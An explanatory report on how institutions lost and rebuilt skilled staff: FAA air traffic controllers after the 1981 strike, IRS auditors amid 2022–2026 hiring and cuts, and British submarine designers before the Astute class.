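The strikers belonged to the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO). Mark (2026) recalls in *Air Traffic Control 45-Years After the PATCO Strike* that the union wanted a $10,000 raise for every controller and a four-day week. Its members walked out on 3 August 1981, although the law forbids federal employees to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, and on 5 August he fired those who stayed out.

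Counts of the strikers differ. *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998), the FAA's own history of the rebuilding, gives 10,438. *Air Traffic Control System*, the National Transportation Safety Board's report on its examination of the system that August and September, gives about 11,400 out of a workforce of 17,272. Some strikers went back to work, which may explain part of the difference, but Mark puts the number dismissed at 11,435.

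In August 1981, 4,669 operational controllers remained. According to GAO's *Serious Problems Concerning the Air Traffic Control Work Force* (1986), about 3,400 fully proficient controllers were left, roughly a quarter of the earlier number.

### Keeping aircraft moving

Supervisors did much of the work at first. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that about 3,000 of them were directing traffic, along with 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike. (The second figure is well below 4,669, perhaps because it dates from the first days.) The armed forces had about 10,000 controllers and sent some to help, who had to study civilian procedures before taking shifts. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the strike, puts the number sent at 900. Officials told Aviation Week (1981) that it might eventually reach 2,000.

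The FAA also reduced the amount of work. In the first weeks, the system could handle only 75 to 83 percent of the airlines' earlier schedules. By October, the agency had announced a cut in scheduled flights to 78 percent and a reservation system for private pilots, according to the NTSB's safety recommendation letter *A-81-145 through -147* (1981). The FAA also merged sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers look after, which reduced the number covering cruising aircraft from 721 to 558. Merging sectors reduces the number of controllers needed but gives each one more airspace to watch.

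Traffic soon began to outgrow the staff. In August 1981, the Atlanta air traffic control center handled 93 percent of its earlier traffic with about 55 percent of its earlier workforce. Some private pilots evaded the limits by filing their flights as air taxis, and controllers added to their own workload by accepting extra aircraft to be helpful. Most of the nearly 200 controllers and supervisors whom the NTSB interviewed said that fatigue was not yet a serious problem because teamwork had raised morale, but they did not expect that to last.

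By 1983, national air traffic was back to about its July 1981 level, with about half the earlier workforce. The traffic figure comes from the NTSB's follow-up letter, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43*, which also describes services that flight counts don't include. The FAA had moved some of the specialists who brief private pilots on the weather into air traffic control. In bad weather, many pilots could not reach the remaining specialists, and some flew with old weather information or none. In 1985, a third of the radar controllers who answered GAO's survey said they often turned down pilots' requests for advice about nearby traffic.

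### When was the workforce rebuilt?

The date depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Before the strike | Afterwards | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights handled | July 1981 volume | About the same by 1983 | About 2 years |
| Headcount, against the FAA's lower target | 16,244 (new target about 12,500) | 12,532 in September 1985 | 4 years |
| Headcount, against the old level | 16,244 | About 14,400 in mid-1995 | Not reached by 1995 |
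| Fully proficient controllers | 13,205 | 8,315 in September 1985 | Probably 11–14 years |

Broach gives two end dates for the recovery: mid-1992, when the FAA no longer needed to hire on a large scale, and mid-1995, when it stopped collecting data on recruits' training at their facilities. The three-year gap is about the time a recruit needed to learn the job. The last large classes left the academy in March 1992, and trainees at centers took slightly over three years on average to certify.

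The estimate of 11 to 14 years is an inference, because Broach does not say how many controllers were fully proficient in the 1990s. The FAA hired only about 100 controllers a year after 1992, so few of its 14,400 controllers in mid-1995 can still have been learning. If fewer than about 1,200 were, the number of fully proficient controllers had passed the old total of 13,205.

The shortage lasted longest at the busiest facilities. In September 1985, about 73 percent of controllers at the larger terminals (airport towers and approach facilities) were fully proficient, but only about half were at centers. The FAA's goal was 75 percent everywhere, and none of the 20 centers in the continental United States had reached it. McLure told Congress that New York Center had lost 243 fully proficient controllers and replaced only 57 in four years. In 1989, GAO still found controllers and supervisors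 worried about shortages, heavy workloads and inadequate training.

Krakowski (2008), in *Air Traffic Control Facility Staffing*, told Congress on the FAA's behalf that the workforce was "once again fully staffed" by 1992. Mark, a former controller, calls this misleading. He argues that the FAA hired enough people to staff its facilities fully before the strike, but then changed its formula and hired only enough to staff them minimally. He is right that the FAA's new target was lower than its old headcount. But the old headcount is an imperfect standard too, because contractors later took over some of the less busy towers that the FAA had staffed.

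### How the FAA trained the replacements

Before the strike, many recruits were former military controllers or had a relative or neighbor in the job. Those sources could not supply enough people afterward, so the FAA advertised to the general public.

Applicants took a civil service aptitude test, part of which showed aircraft on a simplified radar map and asked which ones would get too close to each other. The government gave the test over 400,000 times between 1981 and 1992, counting repeat attempts. Scores predicted how well people would do at the academy, but for most groups of recruits they did not predict who would later certify as a controller. Companies also began coaching applicants for the test, which may have raised scores without improving ability.

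In all, 27,925 people entered the academy. The entry course taught them to direct simulated traffic without radar, in half-hour exercises with an instructor watching each student. The FAA also designed the course to screen recruits, and those who scored below 70 out of 100 usually lost their jobs. At first the FAA taught recruits for centers and terminals separately, but from October 1985 it put everyone through the same nine-week course and used the results to decide where to send them.

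Pass rates fell after the strike, from 67 to 52 percent for center recruits and from 74 to 68 percent for terminal recruits. The most likely reason is that experienced applicants became scarce. Before the strike, 30 percent of entrants had no related experience, compared with 65 percent from 1981 to 1985 and 79 percent from 1986 to 1992. Entrants who had already controlled traffic passed more often, but Broach says only that their declining share may have affected the results.

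Many academy graduates then failed to certify at their first facility. Among graduates whose results the FAA tracked, 71.6 percent of those sent to centers and 83.8 percent of those sent to terminals certified there. The table combines losses at the academy and at the first facility.

| Academy course | Entered | Passed | Certified at first facility | Entrants per certified controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
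| Centers, 1981–85 | 8,536 | 4,463 | 2,758 | 3.1 |
| Terminals, 1981–85 | 4,997 | 3,390 | 2,538 | 2.0 |
| Combined, 1986–92 | 14,392 | 8,148 | 6,245 | 2.3 |
| Total | 27,925 | 16,001 | 11,541 | 2.4 |

The true ratio is a little lower, because some trainees who failed at one facility later certified at an easier one. About 1,200 moved to a terminal or between terminals before certifying. If all of them eventually certified, the FAA needed about 2.2 entrants for each certified controller.

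Even 2.2 entrants per controller is far more than the agency had expected. It had planned to lose 35 percent of recruits in training, which would require about 1.5 entrants per controller. An agency that hired on that assumption and then needed 2.4 would end up with over a third fewer controllers than it wanted. The planned loss rate was close to the rate before the strike, when about 29 percent of recruits left at the academy and 8 percent later, but those recruits had included many more former military controllers.

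The first recruits to reach the facilities were the least likely to certify. Among academy graduates sent to centers, 63 to 66 percent of the classes of 1982 to 1984 certified, compared with 80 to 83 percent of the classes of 1989 to 1991. The rate at terminals also rose, from 76 to 82 percent to about 90 percent.

A shortage of instructors probably explains part of this. In 1982, 3,416 trainees arrived, about one for every fully proficient controller left after the strike, and those controllers also had to handle the traffic. Practice rooms were short of space as well. Fewer trainees arrived after mid-1983, so instructors had more time for each one. Facilities also seem to have given trainees longer before failing them. Center trainees from the 1981–85 courses who failed outright did so after 1.2 years on average, and those from the later course after almost 1.8 years.

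Teaching time may not be the whole explanation, because other things changed at the same time. Some centers reduced training in controlling aircraft without radar. Many of the failures had occurred in that training, and some controllers did not use the skill. Broach concludes that the data cannot separate these causes.

The FAA was also slow to fix its hiring process. In 1988, new recruits still waited an average of 18 months to enter the academy, partly because of background and medical checks. A redesign then cut this to about six weeks. If the FAA had made that change in 1981, it could have chosen from more of its applicants when its staff shortage was worst. Training them would still have been difficult, because the facilities already had more trainees than they could teach well.

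### What the shortcuts did to safety

Before the strike, controllers took four to five years on average to become fully proficient. They spent part of that time waiting, because civil service rules set a minimum time in each pay grade before promotion. The government waived those rules for controllers, and GAO reported that trainees could then qualify in about half the time. They actually took slightly over three years at centers, about two and a half at the busiest terminals and a little over one at the simplest.

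The waiver let fast learners advance sooner without removing anything from the course. But they may have seen fewer unusual situations because they spent less time in the job. Controllers and supervisors told GAO in 1985 that on-the-job training was weakest in emergencies, bad weather, holding patterns (in which aircraft circle while waiting to land) and the use of backup equipment. Facility managers, however, rated the training adequate to excellent.

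Other shortcuts put more pressure on the people who remained. Some trainees taught other trainees. Overtime rose from about 377,000 hours in fiscal 1980 to 908,000 in fiscal 1985, and the FAA told Congress that careful use of overtime was cheaper than restoring the old staffing levels. It also reported that overtime was falling. Overtime did fall across the whole system in 1984, but it rose by over 6 percent at the centers, where the shortage was worst.

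GAO concluded in 1986 that the FAA was stretching controllers too thin, and recommended limits on air traffic until the agency met its goals for overtime and fully proficient staff. FAA officials confirmed the data but took no position on the conclusions. The agency had been assuring Congress that controllers could maintain a proper margin of safety.

Much of GAO's evidence was opinion, which varied by rank. Seventy percent of radar controllers said they had to handle too much traffic at peak times. Supervisors thought this was true of 38 percent of the controllers under them, and facility managers put it at 4 percent. Controllers had an interest in getting more colleagues, and managers in saying that their facilities ran well. The supervisors' answers may be the most useful, because supervisors watched the work closely and often did it themselves. Seventy-two percent of them said the lack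 of fully proficient controllers was harming safety. Yet most of each group rated the system's overall safety as adequate to excellent.

The NTSB found no significant number of accidents caused in part by air traffic control between the strike and the end of 1982, though it thought the margin of safety was thinner than it should be. Serious accidents are rare even when a system is under strain, so 17 months with few of them is weak evidence that the margin was unchanged.

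Near misses and other errors would be a better guide if controllers reported them reliably. *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace* found fewer reported errors per flight after the strike, up to July 1982, than before it. But NTSB investigators checking radar recordings found cases where aircraft had come too close and nobody had reported it. Controllers had failed to report errors before the strike too, so underreporting would distort the comparison only if it got worse. It may well have, because the supervisors who would normally have noticed errors were busy directing traffic themselves.

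The Flight Safety Foundation's two assessments suggest that the risk increased as traffic grew. In January 1982, when the FAA had very few fully proficient controllers, the Foundation judged the system as safe as before the strike. It judged the system less safe in 1986, even though the FAA had more than twice as many fully proficient controllers as just after the strike. The main difference was traffic, which the FAA had capped in 1981 and then allowed to grow to record levels. The Foundation had advised the agency in 1982 to relax the limits only as staffing improved.

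### Why recovery was possible

The FAA kept enough skilled people to train new controllers. New York Center, for example, still had about 100 fully proficient controllers who knew its airspace. Supervisors were just as important, because most had been controllers and could return to directing traffic immediately. They served as a core of experienced staff, although the FAA had not employed them for that purpose.

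The FAA also had a working academy, with entry courses it had set up in 1976 after a period when about 41 percent of trainees failed or left at their facilities, typically two or three years into the job. After the strike, the academy took in 13,533 people in four years, compared with 8,262 in the previous five and a half, without redesigning its courses. Nearly 12,000 of the people who entered between 1981 and 1992 failed or withdrew there. Without the academy, many of them would have gone straight to facilities and taken up the time of the few controllers who could teach.

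The NTSB concluded in 1981 that the FAA had also kept the system running without changing or compromising any basic procedure. New recruits therefore learned a well-defined job from people who were already doing it.

The FAA could also hire controllers who had been trained at the military's expense. About 2,400 of the people who entered its academy between 1981 and 1985 had already worked in air traffic control, even though the proportion of experienced entrants had fallen. When the armed forces shrank in 1988, the FAA hired about 600 military controllers and sent them directly to facilities. But this supply depended on the military's own needs. By 2008, the Defense Department was paying controllers up to $60,000 to re-enlist, and GAO found that fewer were applying to the FAA.

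The government did not let the dismissed controllers, its largest reserve of skilled workers, apply for their old jobs until August 1993, when the rebuilding was nearly over.

### The retirement wave

Hiring so many people of similar age created a second shortage a generation later. *Key Issues Facing the Federal Aviation Administration's Controller Workforce* (Scovel, 2008) reports that the FAA hired over 8,700 controllers in 1982 and 1983 and then an average of 2,655 a year until 1991. By April 1996, about 88 percent of controllers had joined since the strike, and 63 percent were in their thirties. Few were leaving, so the FAA hired very few younger people who could later replace them.

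Controllers could retire after 25 years' service, so the agency had plenty of warning of the retirements. In *Air Traffic Control* (2002), GAO told it to prepare for thousands of departures. In *Plan Still Needed to Meet Challenges to Effectively Managing Air Traffic Controller*, Hecker (2004) repeated the warning that about 7,000 controllers, almost half the workforce, would retire within ten years.

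Controllers left sooner than the FAA expected. In fiscal 2005 to 2007, 3,300 left, 23 percent more than it had forecast. Of the 1,876 who retired, only 37 had reached the compulsory retirement age of 56. The FAA hired enough trainees to replace everyone who left, and total headcount rose slightly between April 2004 and April 2008, from 14,537 to 14,580. But the number of fully certified controllers fell from 12,328 to 10,964 over the same period. The FAA planned to hire about 17,000 more people by 2017, which was more than its entire controller workforce.

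This loss was easier to manage than the one in 1981 because it was gradual, and some of those leaving could stay on to teach. In fiscal 2007, over 100 retired controllers came back as contract instructors, joining about 200 already doing that work. But the training burden varied widely between facilities. In 2008, Pittsburgh's tower had no trainees, while two-thirds of the controllers at Rochester's tower were trainees.

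Scovel asked the FAA to publish separate counts of certified controllers and trainees for each facility. The agency refused, saying the figures would be of little use to readers of its workforce plan. Twenty-two years earlier, GAO had asked the agency to stop combining the two groups in its reports to Congress.

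## What happened when the US tax agency lost, rehired and again lost its auditors?

The IRS used money that Congress approved in 2022 to expand its audit and collection staff by over a third in one year. By January 2026, it had fewer of these staff than before the expansion. If auditors still took 26 months to train, as they did in the late 1980s, few of those hired with the new money had finished training when the cuts began in early 2025.

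Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) reports the figures below, which come from TIGTA, the Treasury's tax inspector general. Examination means auditing, and collection means pursuing tax that the IRS already knows someone owes.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
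| New audits of people reporting over $400,000 | About 35,000 | About 58,000 | About 43,000 |
| New audits of partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Extra tax proposed after audits | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collection | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
| All enforcement revenue | $86.1 billion | $98.7 billion | $93.8 billion |

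By 10 January 2026, examination and collection staff had fallen again, to 17,517. That was 13 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2023.

### Why the first loss was hard to see

The IRS had around 100,000 employees for much of the late 1990s and early 2000s. By 2022, after a decade of budget cuts, it had fewer staff than at any time since the 1970s, according to Federal News Network's *IRS workforce surpasses 100,000 employees, but faces ‘war of attrition’ retaining staff*.

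The 1981 air traffic controllers' strike disrupted air travel within hours, but an unaudited tax return causes no disruption. Taxpayers noticed the IRS's unanswered phones, long waits for help and late refunds, while nobody complains about not being audited.

The main measure of what the IRS misses is the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS projects a gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022, of which $539 billion comes from people who filed a return but reported too little tax. The estimate runs several years late, partly because it draws on audits that auditors must first finish. If the IRS does fewer audits, it also has less evidence of how much it is missing.

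### Hiring faster than the agency could teach

The IRS hired 7,211 people across all its jobs in fiscal 2023, 18,901 in fiscal 2024 and 4,536 in the next four months, according to TIGTA's *Despite Progress Made Onboarding New Employees, Many Did Not Timely Receive Equipment* (2026). But 9,741 people left in fiscal 2024, so the agency had to hire about two people to gain one. It was also badly prepared for so many recruits. From a sample, TIGTA estimated that 40 percent of the 2024 hires waited more than five working days for a laptop. Some new staff worked in temporary areas under temporary managers until their training began.

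Congress also cut the funding it gave the IRS in 2022 three times between 2023 and March 2025, about the time it takes to train one revenue agent. Those cuts reduced the funding from $79.4 billion to $37.6 billion, and further laws reduced the amount the IRS could spend to $25.9 billion, according to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026).

Under the old 26-month training schedule, only revenue agents who joined before about December 2022 would have finished by February 2025. Those who joined during fiscal 2024 would have finished between December 2025 and November 2026. A newly trained agent might still not be ready to audit a multinational company alone.

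The recruits also needed coaches. Accounting Today's *IRS lost 31% of auditors in DOGE downsizing* reports that just over 3,600 revenue agents, 31 percent of the total, left early in 2025. This implies that the IRS had about 11,600 agents beforehand. If 3,000 of them were still trainees, the 1980s ratio of one coach to three trainees would have required 1,000 of the other 8,600 to work as coaches.

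Partnership audits suggest that the hiring drive reduced some work at first. The IRS wanted to audit more large partnerships, whose returns are often complicated. But in fiscal 2024 it began 66 percent fewer partnership audits than the year before, even though its staff was growing. TIGTA blamed a reorganization, staff moves and training delays, so training does not explain the whole drop. That same year, the IRS began many more audits of people with high incomes.

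Audit revenue rose by 41 percent in fiscal 2024, but the new recruits probably contributed little to the increase. Audits often take years to produce money, so most of the revenue must have come from cases that experienced agents had opened earlier.

### The cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the government began dismissing recent recruits and offering other employees incentives to resign or retire early. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) counts 31,273 departures from the IRS between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30 percent of its workforce. About 33 percent of revenue agents left.

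That share was 31 percent in the first count, but TIGTA had lowered it to 26 percent by the summer, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2025). It probably fell because the IRS reinstated some dismissed recruits in May 2025 after court challenges. But of the 7,315 recent recruits who received dismissal notices, 4,419 had resigned or taken an incentive to leave by January 2026.

The IRS puts the average cost of recruiting, hiring and training an employee at $10,350. At that rate, replacing those 4,419 people would cost about $46 million. But the average covers every job in the agency, and an auditor, who needs two years of training and part of a coach's time, must cost far more to replace.

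The oldest and youngest employees left at the highest rates. Across the IRS, 40 percent of staff aged 55 or over and 43 percent of those under 25 left. If auditors followed the same pattern, the agency lost many of its best teachers and many of the people they were teaching. In late 2025 it also sent layoff notices to 274 employees of IRS University, its training arm, though court orders later cancelled the notices.

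The IRS remained under a hiring freeze, with limited exceptions mainly for customer service. Between September 2025 and January 2026 it filled 2,287 jobs in taxpayer services, almost all of them answering taxpayers' calls. Existing employees took 590 of these jobs. The agency also invited back 1,262 people who had accepted deferred resignation, and 422 returned. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reported in October that the agency had made over 4,000 hires during 2026 but its headcount had barely changed.

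The IRS may not intend to rebuild its audit staff. It had seven commissioners between January and August 2025, and it put its earlier workforce plans on hold while it wrote a new plan. Its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers he felt good about the number of employees he had (Government Executive, March 2026). Under the old schedule, a revenue agent hired in January 2027 would finish training in March 2029.

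### Why revenue held up while audits fell

Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025, 4.2 percent more than the year before, while the IRS began 30 percent fewer audits of individuals. This was possible because people pay nearly all their tax without any enforcement. Revenue from all enforcement equaled less than 2 percent of the total, and revenue from audits about 0.1 percent. Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion, far too little to show up in national tax receipts.

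Enforcement revenue is a better guide, but most of it comes from collection. The IRS paused many automatic collection notices during and after the pandemic and restarted several kinds in February 2024. In fiscal 2025 it sent about 3.2 million notices to people who had not filed returns, up from none in fiscal 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. Software can send such notices without an auditor. Finding income that someone has left off a return is much harder, and unreported income accounts for most of the tax gap.

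Revenue per employee can be even more misleading. The IRS unit that collects debts by phone and letter brought in $14.1 billion in fiscal 2025, or $4.9 million per employee, compared with $2.6 million the year before. But that calculation uses year-end staffing, after many of the people who helped collect the money had left. Dividing by the average of the two year-end staff counts gives about $3.7 million. TIGTA warned against reading the increase as simply a gain in productivity, because the restarted notices had also brought in more money.

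Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose again in the first five months of fiscal 2026, by 12 percent (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald). Bisignano cited the same increase to senators in April and said the agency had collected about $2 billion from its five largest cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). That equals almost a third of all audit revenue in fiscal 2025, so a few large cases can change the total substantially. These cases may have begun years earlier, when the IRS had more auditors.

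The number of new audits shows a loss of capacity sooner than revenue does. In the division that audits small businesses and self-employed people, officials opened no new cases from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because they did not know what resources they would have. The missing audits would have produced revenue in 2027 or 2028, when few people are likely to connect the shortfall with the cuts. The extra tax that auditors propose is another early sign, and it was already falling before the cuts.

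The IRS also has less money for enforcement. It used up its enforcement funds from the 2022 law at the end of 2025 and expected to spend $5.1 billion on enforcement in fiscal 2026, down from $7.2 billion the year before.

### Can AI replace the missing auditors?

Bisignano thinks technology can make up for much of the loss. At the April hearing, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked how a 19 percent staff cut had affected audits in the large-business division. Bisignano answered that technology had made up the difference, FedScoop reported. By October he was promoting an "AI-first IRS".

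The agency listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of those 126, 43 dealt with tax compliance or fraud, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. Most of these systems give a return a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official then decides whether to go ahead. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the agency had hundreds of AI uses by September 2026 and had not yet assessed some of them for risk.

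These tools could help a smaller staff do more by choosing better which returns to audit, so that auditors don't spend months on returns that turn out to be correct. In 2025, the extra tax the IRS proposed after its simpler audits, which it conducts by mail, rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion, though AI may have had little to do with that.

Proposed tax from field audits, in which auditors examine more complex returns, fell from $24.1 billion in fiscal 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025. After a return is chosen for a field audit, staff still have to obtain the records, question the taxpayer's explanation and defend the result on appeal. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might never use a model it had built to prioritize returns for audit, because the program might have no staff left to audit them.

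The cuts also removed people who built and supervised the AI. The IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and the team overseeing AI across the agency lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. A separate technology team paused support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. IRS officials told GAO that they had not worked out which AI skills the agency needed or how to replace those it had lost, and the agency agreed to work out both.

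Restarted notices and older cases could account for the rise in enforcement revenue, so the rise does not show whether AI is replacing auditors. A better test would compare how much tax remains after any appeals, per hour of auditor time, with and without the AI tools. GAO found that the IRS had not recorded the expected benefit for over a quarter of its AI uses, which will make those uses harder to judge. TIGTA planned to review how well the IRS was using technology in audits and collection.

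The IRS uses the results of past audits to train its models for choosing which returns to audit, so even good models may get worse if it does fewer audits. Officials told GAO that the agency might not have enough new results to retrain its models when tax law changes and people find new ways to underpay. In 2025 Congress created deductions for tips and overtime pay. When the first claims arrived in 2026, the IRS had no past audits of either deduction to train a model on.

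## What did Britain's pause in submarine building cost?

In the 1990s, Britain lost much of its skill in designing and building nuclear submarines because it went years without starting a new one. When it began again, with the Astute class of attack submarines, the first boat was 57 months late. By 2009, the expected cost of the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, above the original price.

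These figures appear in *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study of the Astute programme by RAND, an American research institute, for Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD). The study identifies the gap in submarine work as a big contributor to the programme's problems, but does not estimate how much of the delay or extra cost the gap caused. Many other things went wrong at the same time.

### How the gap arose

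The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, in northwest England, built all but three of Britain's first 26 nuclear submarines. Until the 1990s, the first boats of successive classes entered service eight to ten years apart. An earlier RAND study, *Sustaining Design and Production Resources* (2005), explained that designing and building the first boat of a new attack class took about ten years, so designers could move straight from one class to the next.

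In the 1980s the MOD was planning an ambitious new attack submarine to counter Soviet ones. When the Cold War ended, it replaced that plan with a cheaper boat based on existing classes, which delayed the start of a new design by about a decade. Meanwhile, Barrow was finishing the four Vanguard submarines, which carry Britain's nuclear missiles.

The length of the gap depends on which part of the work one counts.

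| Work | Last Vanguard-era date | First Astute date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to build a submarine | February 1993 | January 2001 | Almost 8 years |
| Commissioning a submarine | November 1999 | August 2010 | Almost 11 years |
| Bringing the first boat of a class into service | 1993 | 2010 | About 17 years |

The 17-year gap matters most for designers, who do most of their work on the first boat of a class. Welders and fitters also work on the later boats, so their gap was shorter.

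Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 in 1990 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. The yard took on naval tankers and amphibious ships to fill the time, which kept some people employed. But surface ships are much simpler than nuclear submarines, and workers had to do nuclear work to keep their nuclear qualifications. When the Astute contract arrived in March 1997, Barrow's remaining designers had to divide their time between the submarine and the surface ships.

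### How the ministry lost its expertise

Up to the Vanguard class, the MOD did much of the early design itself. It employed hundreds of engineers and designers, bought the reactor and most major equipment, and kept about 50 people at Barrow to check the work. In the 1990s the government decided that private companies could do much of this more cheaply. The ministry closed the organisations that had overseen construction and testing, its corps of naval designers stopped recruiting, and its team at Barrow fell to four people.

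For Astute, the MOD made the contractor the design authority, so the contractor decided on the design and judged whether the boat matched it. Officials assumed that the ministry's experts would follow the work into industry, but many had already retired or found other careers.

The contractor, GEC Marconi, had never designed a submarine. It bought the Barrow yard in 1995, during the competition for the contract, but based its design team in Farnborough, near London. Britain still had some experienced submarine designers at Barrow who had worked on Vanguard, but they were not on the team.

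The MOD called its new approach "eyes on, hands off", but it had too few people at the yard to monitor the work closely, and neither it nor the contractor had an effective way of tracking progress. In August 2002, more than five years after signing the contract, the MOD found that the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

### Which skills were missing

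At the start, nobody fully understood how hard it would be to combine parts of existing submarines in a new one. The MOD had expected to need new designs for only four of Astute's 13 major systems, but ten turned out to be new or heavily modified. The Vanguard reactor needed a wider hull than the previous attack submarines had, and Astute grew to over 7,000 tons, compared with their 5,200. Experienced designers might have recognized the difficulty sooner, though optimism about costs could have misled them too.

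At Barrow, managers had lost much of their knowledge of how to organise submarine construction. They began building before most of the design was complete and without a full plan linking it to each stage of the work. Workers later had to tear out and replace some of what they had installed.

The skills that survived did not always fit the new methods. Barrow's craftsmen were used to drawings with little detail and decided from experience how to build from them, but the new drawings specified the steps. This caused confusion and delay until the workers learned to use the new drawings and the designers adapted them to the workers' needs.

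Testing also suffered. Planning for it began about five years after the contract, and nobody had worked out how to check that the boat met each requirement. Staff at the Plymouth dockyard, who repaired and refuelled Britain's submarines, had relevant experience, but they worked for a different company and the Barrow shipyard did not bring them in. After the launch in 2007, an oil pump failed and two turbine generators ran metal on metal, damaging their bearings. RAND blames such mishaps on lost knowledge and the lack of a structured test programme.

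Suppliers had also left the industry. The MOD had planned to reuse many parts from older submarines, but most were no longer available, and finding and approving new suppliers took time. In 2005, RAND was not very worried about suppliers of non-nuclear parts, because Barrow had found replacements or alternatives for all five that had recently stopped trading. The two accounts are compatible, since replacing a supplier can still cause a long delay.

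### New software, inexperienced users

The MOD and GEC Marconi both expected three-dimensional design software to reduce the hours needed for Astute. For Vanguard, hundreds of draughtsmen had drawn in two dimensions, and the yard had built wooden mock-ups to check where pipes and cables would fit. Astute's designers did not use mock-ups.

The Barrow shipyard had started using three-dimensional design software for its surface ships, but that version was nowhere near adequate for a densely packed submarine. The Ministry of Defence and the contractor assumed that designers could install the software and start work. Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, had already learned that a yard must first adapt such software extensively to its own project. Britain also had few designers who knew how to use it. The software raised the cost of the design, and few drawings were ready when construction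 began.

RAND thinks adopting the software was probably the right decision, and the mistake was to underestimate how hard the change would be. Barrow was learning a new tool when it had few people who could tell whether its output made sense. A full team of submarine designers would still have had to learn the software, but they could have checked the results against what they already knew.

### How Electric Boat helped

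In 2003 the MOD arranged through the US government for Electric Boat to help. About 100 of the company's experienced designers and managers worked on Astute. Around a dozen moved to Barrow, and the rest worked in the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, helped produce detailed drawings, and taught the yard to fit equipment into hull sections standing upright instead of lying on their sides. They also helped write the missing construction plan and improve the system for tracking progress. Eventually an Electric Boat employee took charge of the whole project at Barrow.

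Electric Boat had these people partly because the US Navy had bought an extra submarine, USS Jimmy Carter, to keep the yard working when the United States faced its own gap in submarine building. In the early 1990s, RAND had estimated that closing the yard and reopening it later would cost about £1 billion, mostly for rebuilding and retraining the workforce. Britain could therefore draw on a workforce that the US government had paid to maintain. Without an ally that had kept its skills, a country would have had to learn by trial and error.

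### How much of the overrun came from lost skill?

The contract would probably have gone over budget even with a fully skilled workforce, because its price was too low. GEC Marconi had originally allowed £451 million for unexpected problems, but price negotiations reduced this to £133 million, about 5 percent of the contract. Complex projects normally allow 10 to 15 percent or more. Keeping the original allowance would have raised the starting price by £318 million and reduced the measured overrun by the same amount, even if the work at the yard had gone exactly as it did.

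Other terms of the contract made the work less efficient. The MOD paid the contractor partly according to how much pipe, cable and ventilation it had installed, which encouraged it to install them before the design was ready. The contract also set a maximum price, so the MOD was reluctant to ask for changes it might have to pay for.

Inflation and changes in the yard's workload also raised costs. In 2007 the MOD added £580 million to the contract, equal to 43 percent of the £1.35 billion overrun. RAND attributes the addition to inflation and to assumptions about Barrow's schedule that proved wrong. Inexperience may have caused some of the schedule trouble, so part of this sum may also be a cost of lost skill.

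The effect of Astute's requirements is harder to judge. The contract contained about 13,000 technical requirements, some of which conflicted, and settling them delayed the design. But RAND concludes that Astute's problems had little to do with the performance the navy wanted, which was only a modest step beyond existing submarines. The ambitious goal was to get that performance cheaply while reorganising the industry.

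Astute's delay gives a rough idea of how long rebuilding took. The submarine entered service more than 13 years after the contract, while the first boat of an attack class usually takes about ten. That made it three years or more late by the usual standard, and nearly five years late by the contract's own schedule. Poor contracting caused some of the delay, but the delay would have been longer if Barrow had relearned the work without Electric Boat's help.

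RAND criticises the MOD for leaving the cost and time of rebuilding out of its plans, but does not conclude that Britain should necessarily have avoided the gap. A government might reasonably accept a gap if rebuilding later is cheaper than paying people through it, but it needs estimates of both costs to make that choice.

### What would it cost to keep the designers?

In 2005, as the Astute design neared completion, Barrow was again about to lose submarine designers. RAND estimated that Britain needed a core of about 200 designers, engineers and draughtsmen, including some at suppliers, to keep its submarine skills between programmes. Keeping them would cost roughly £15 million a year, or £75,000 per person.

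The core would have to expand quickly when a new programme began. For a class to replace Vanguard, RAND assumed 15 years of work totalling about 11 million hours, with a peak of about 750 designers and engineers in the sixth year. Many of them could come from surface shipbuilding. The people leading the design would be much harder to replace, because they needed 10 to 15 years of experience.

RAND did not estimate the cost of rebuilding the British design team from scratch, but the Astute overrun allows a rough comparison. Keeping a core of 200 people for the 17 years between the first Vanguard and the first Astute, at £15 million a year, would have cost £255 million. The core would have paid for itself if it had prevented about a fifth of the overrun. The £255 million figure is somewhat too high, because designers had other submarine work for part of that time. But the core would not have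 preserved the skills of craftsmen, test staff or the ministry's own experts, and the sums are in the prices of different years.

Paying people does not guarantee that they stay skilled. RAND suggested that the core could improve the Astute design, draw up concepts for future submarines and work on unmanned underwater vehicles. Concept studies would employ only 25 to 50 people, and unmanned vehicles have no crew and almost certainly no reactor. Designers also learn less from a submarine that nobody builds, because they never find out whether it would have worked. RAND concluded that all these projects together would not be enough to keep the core skilled.

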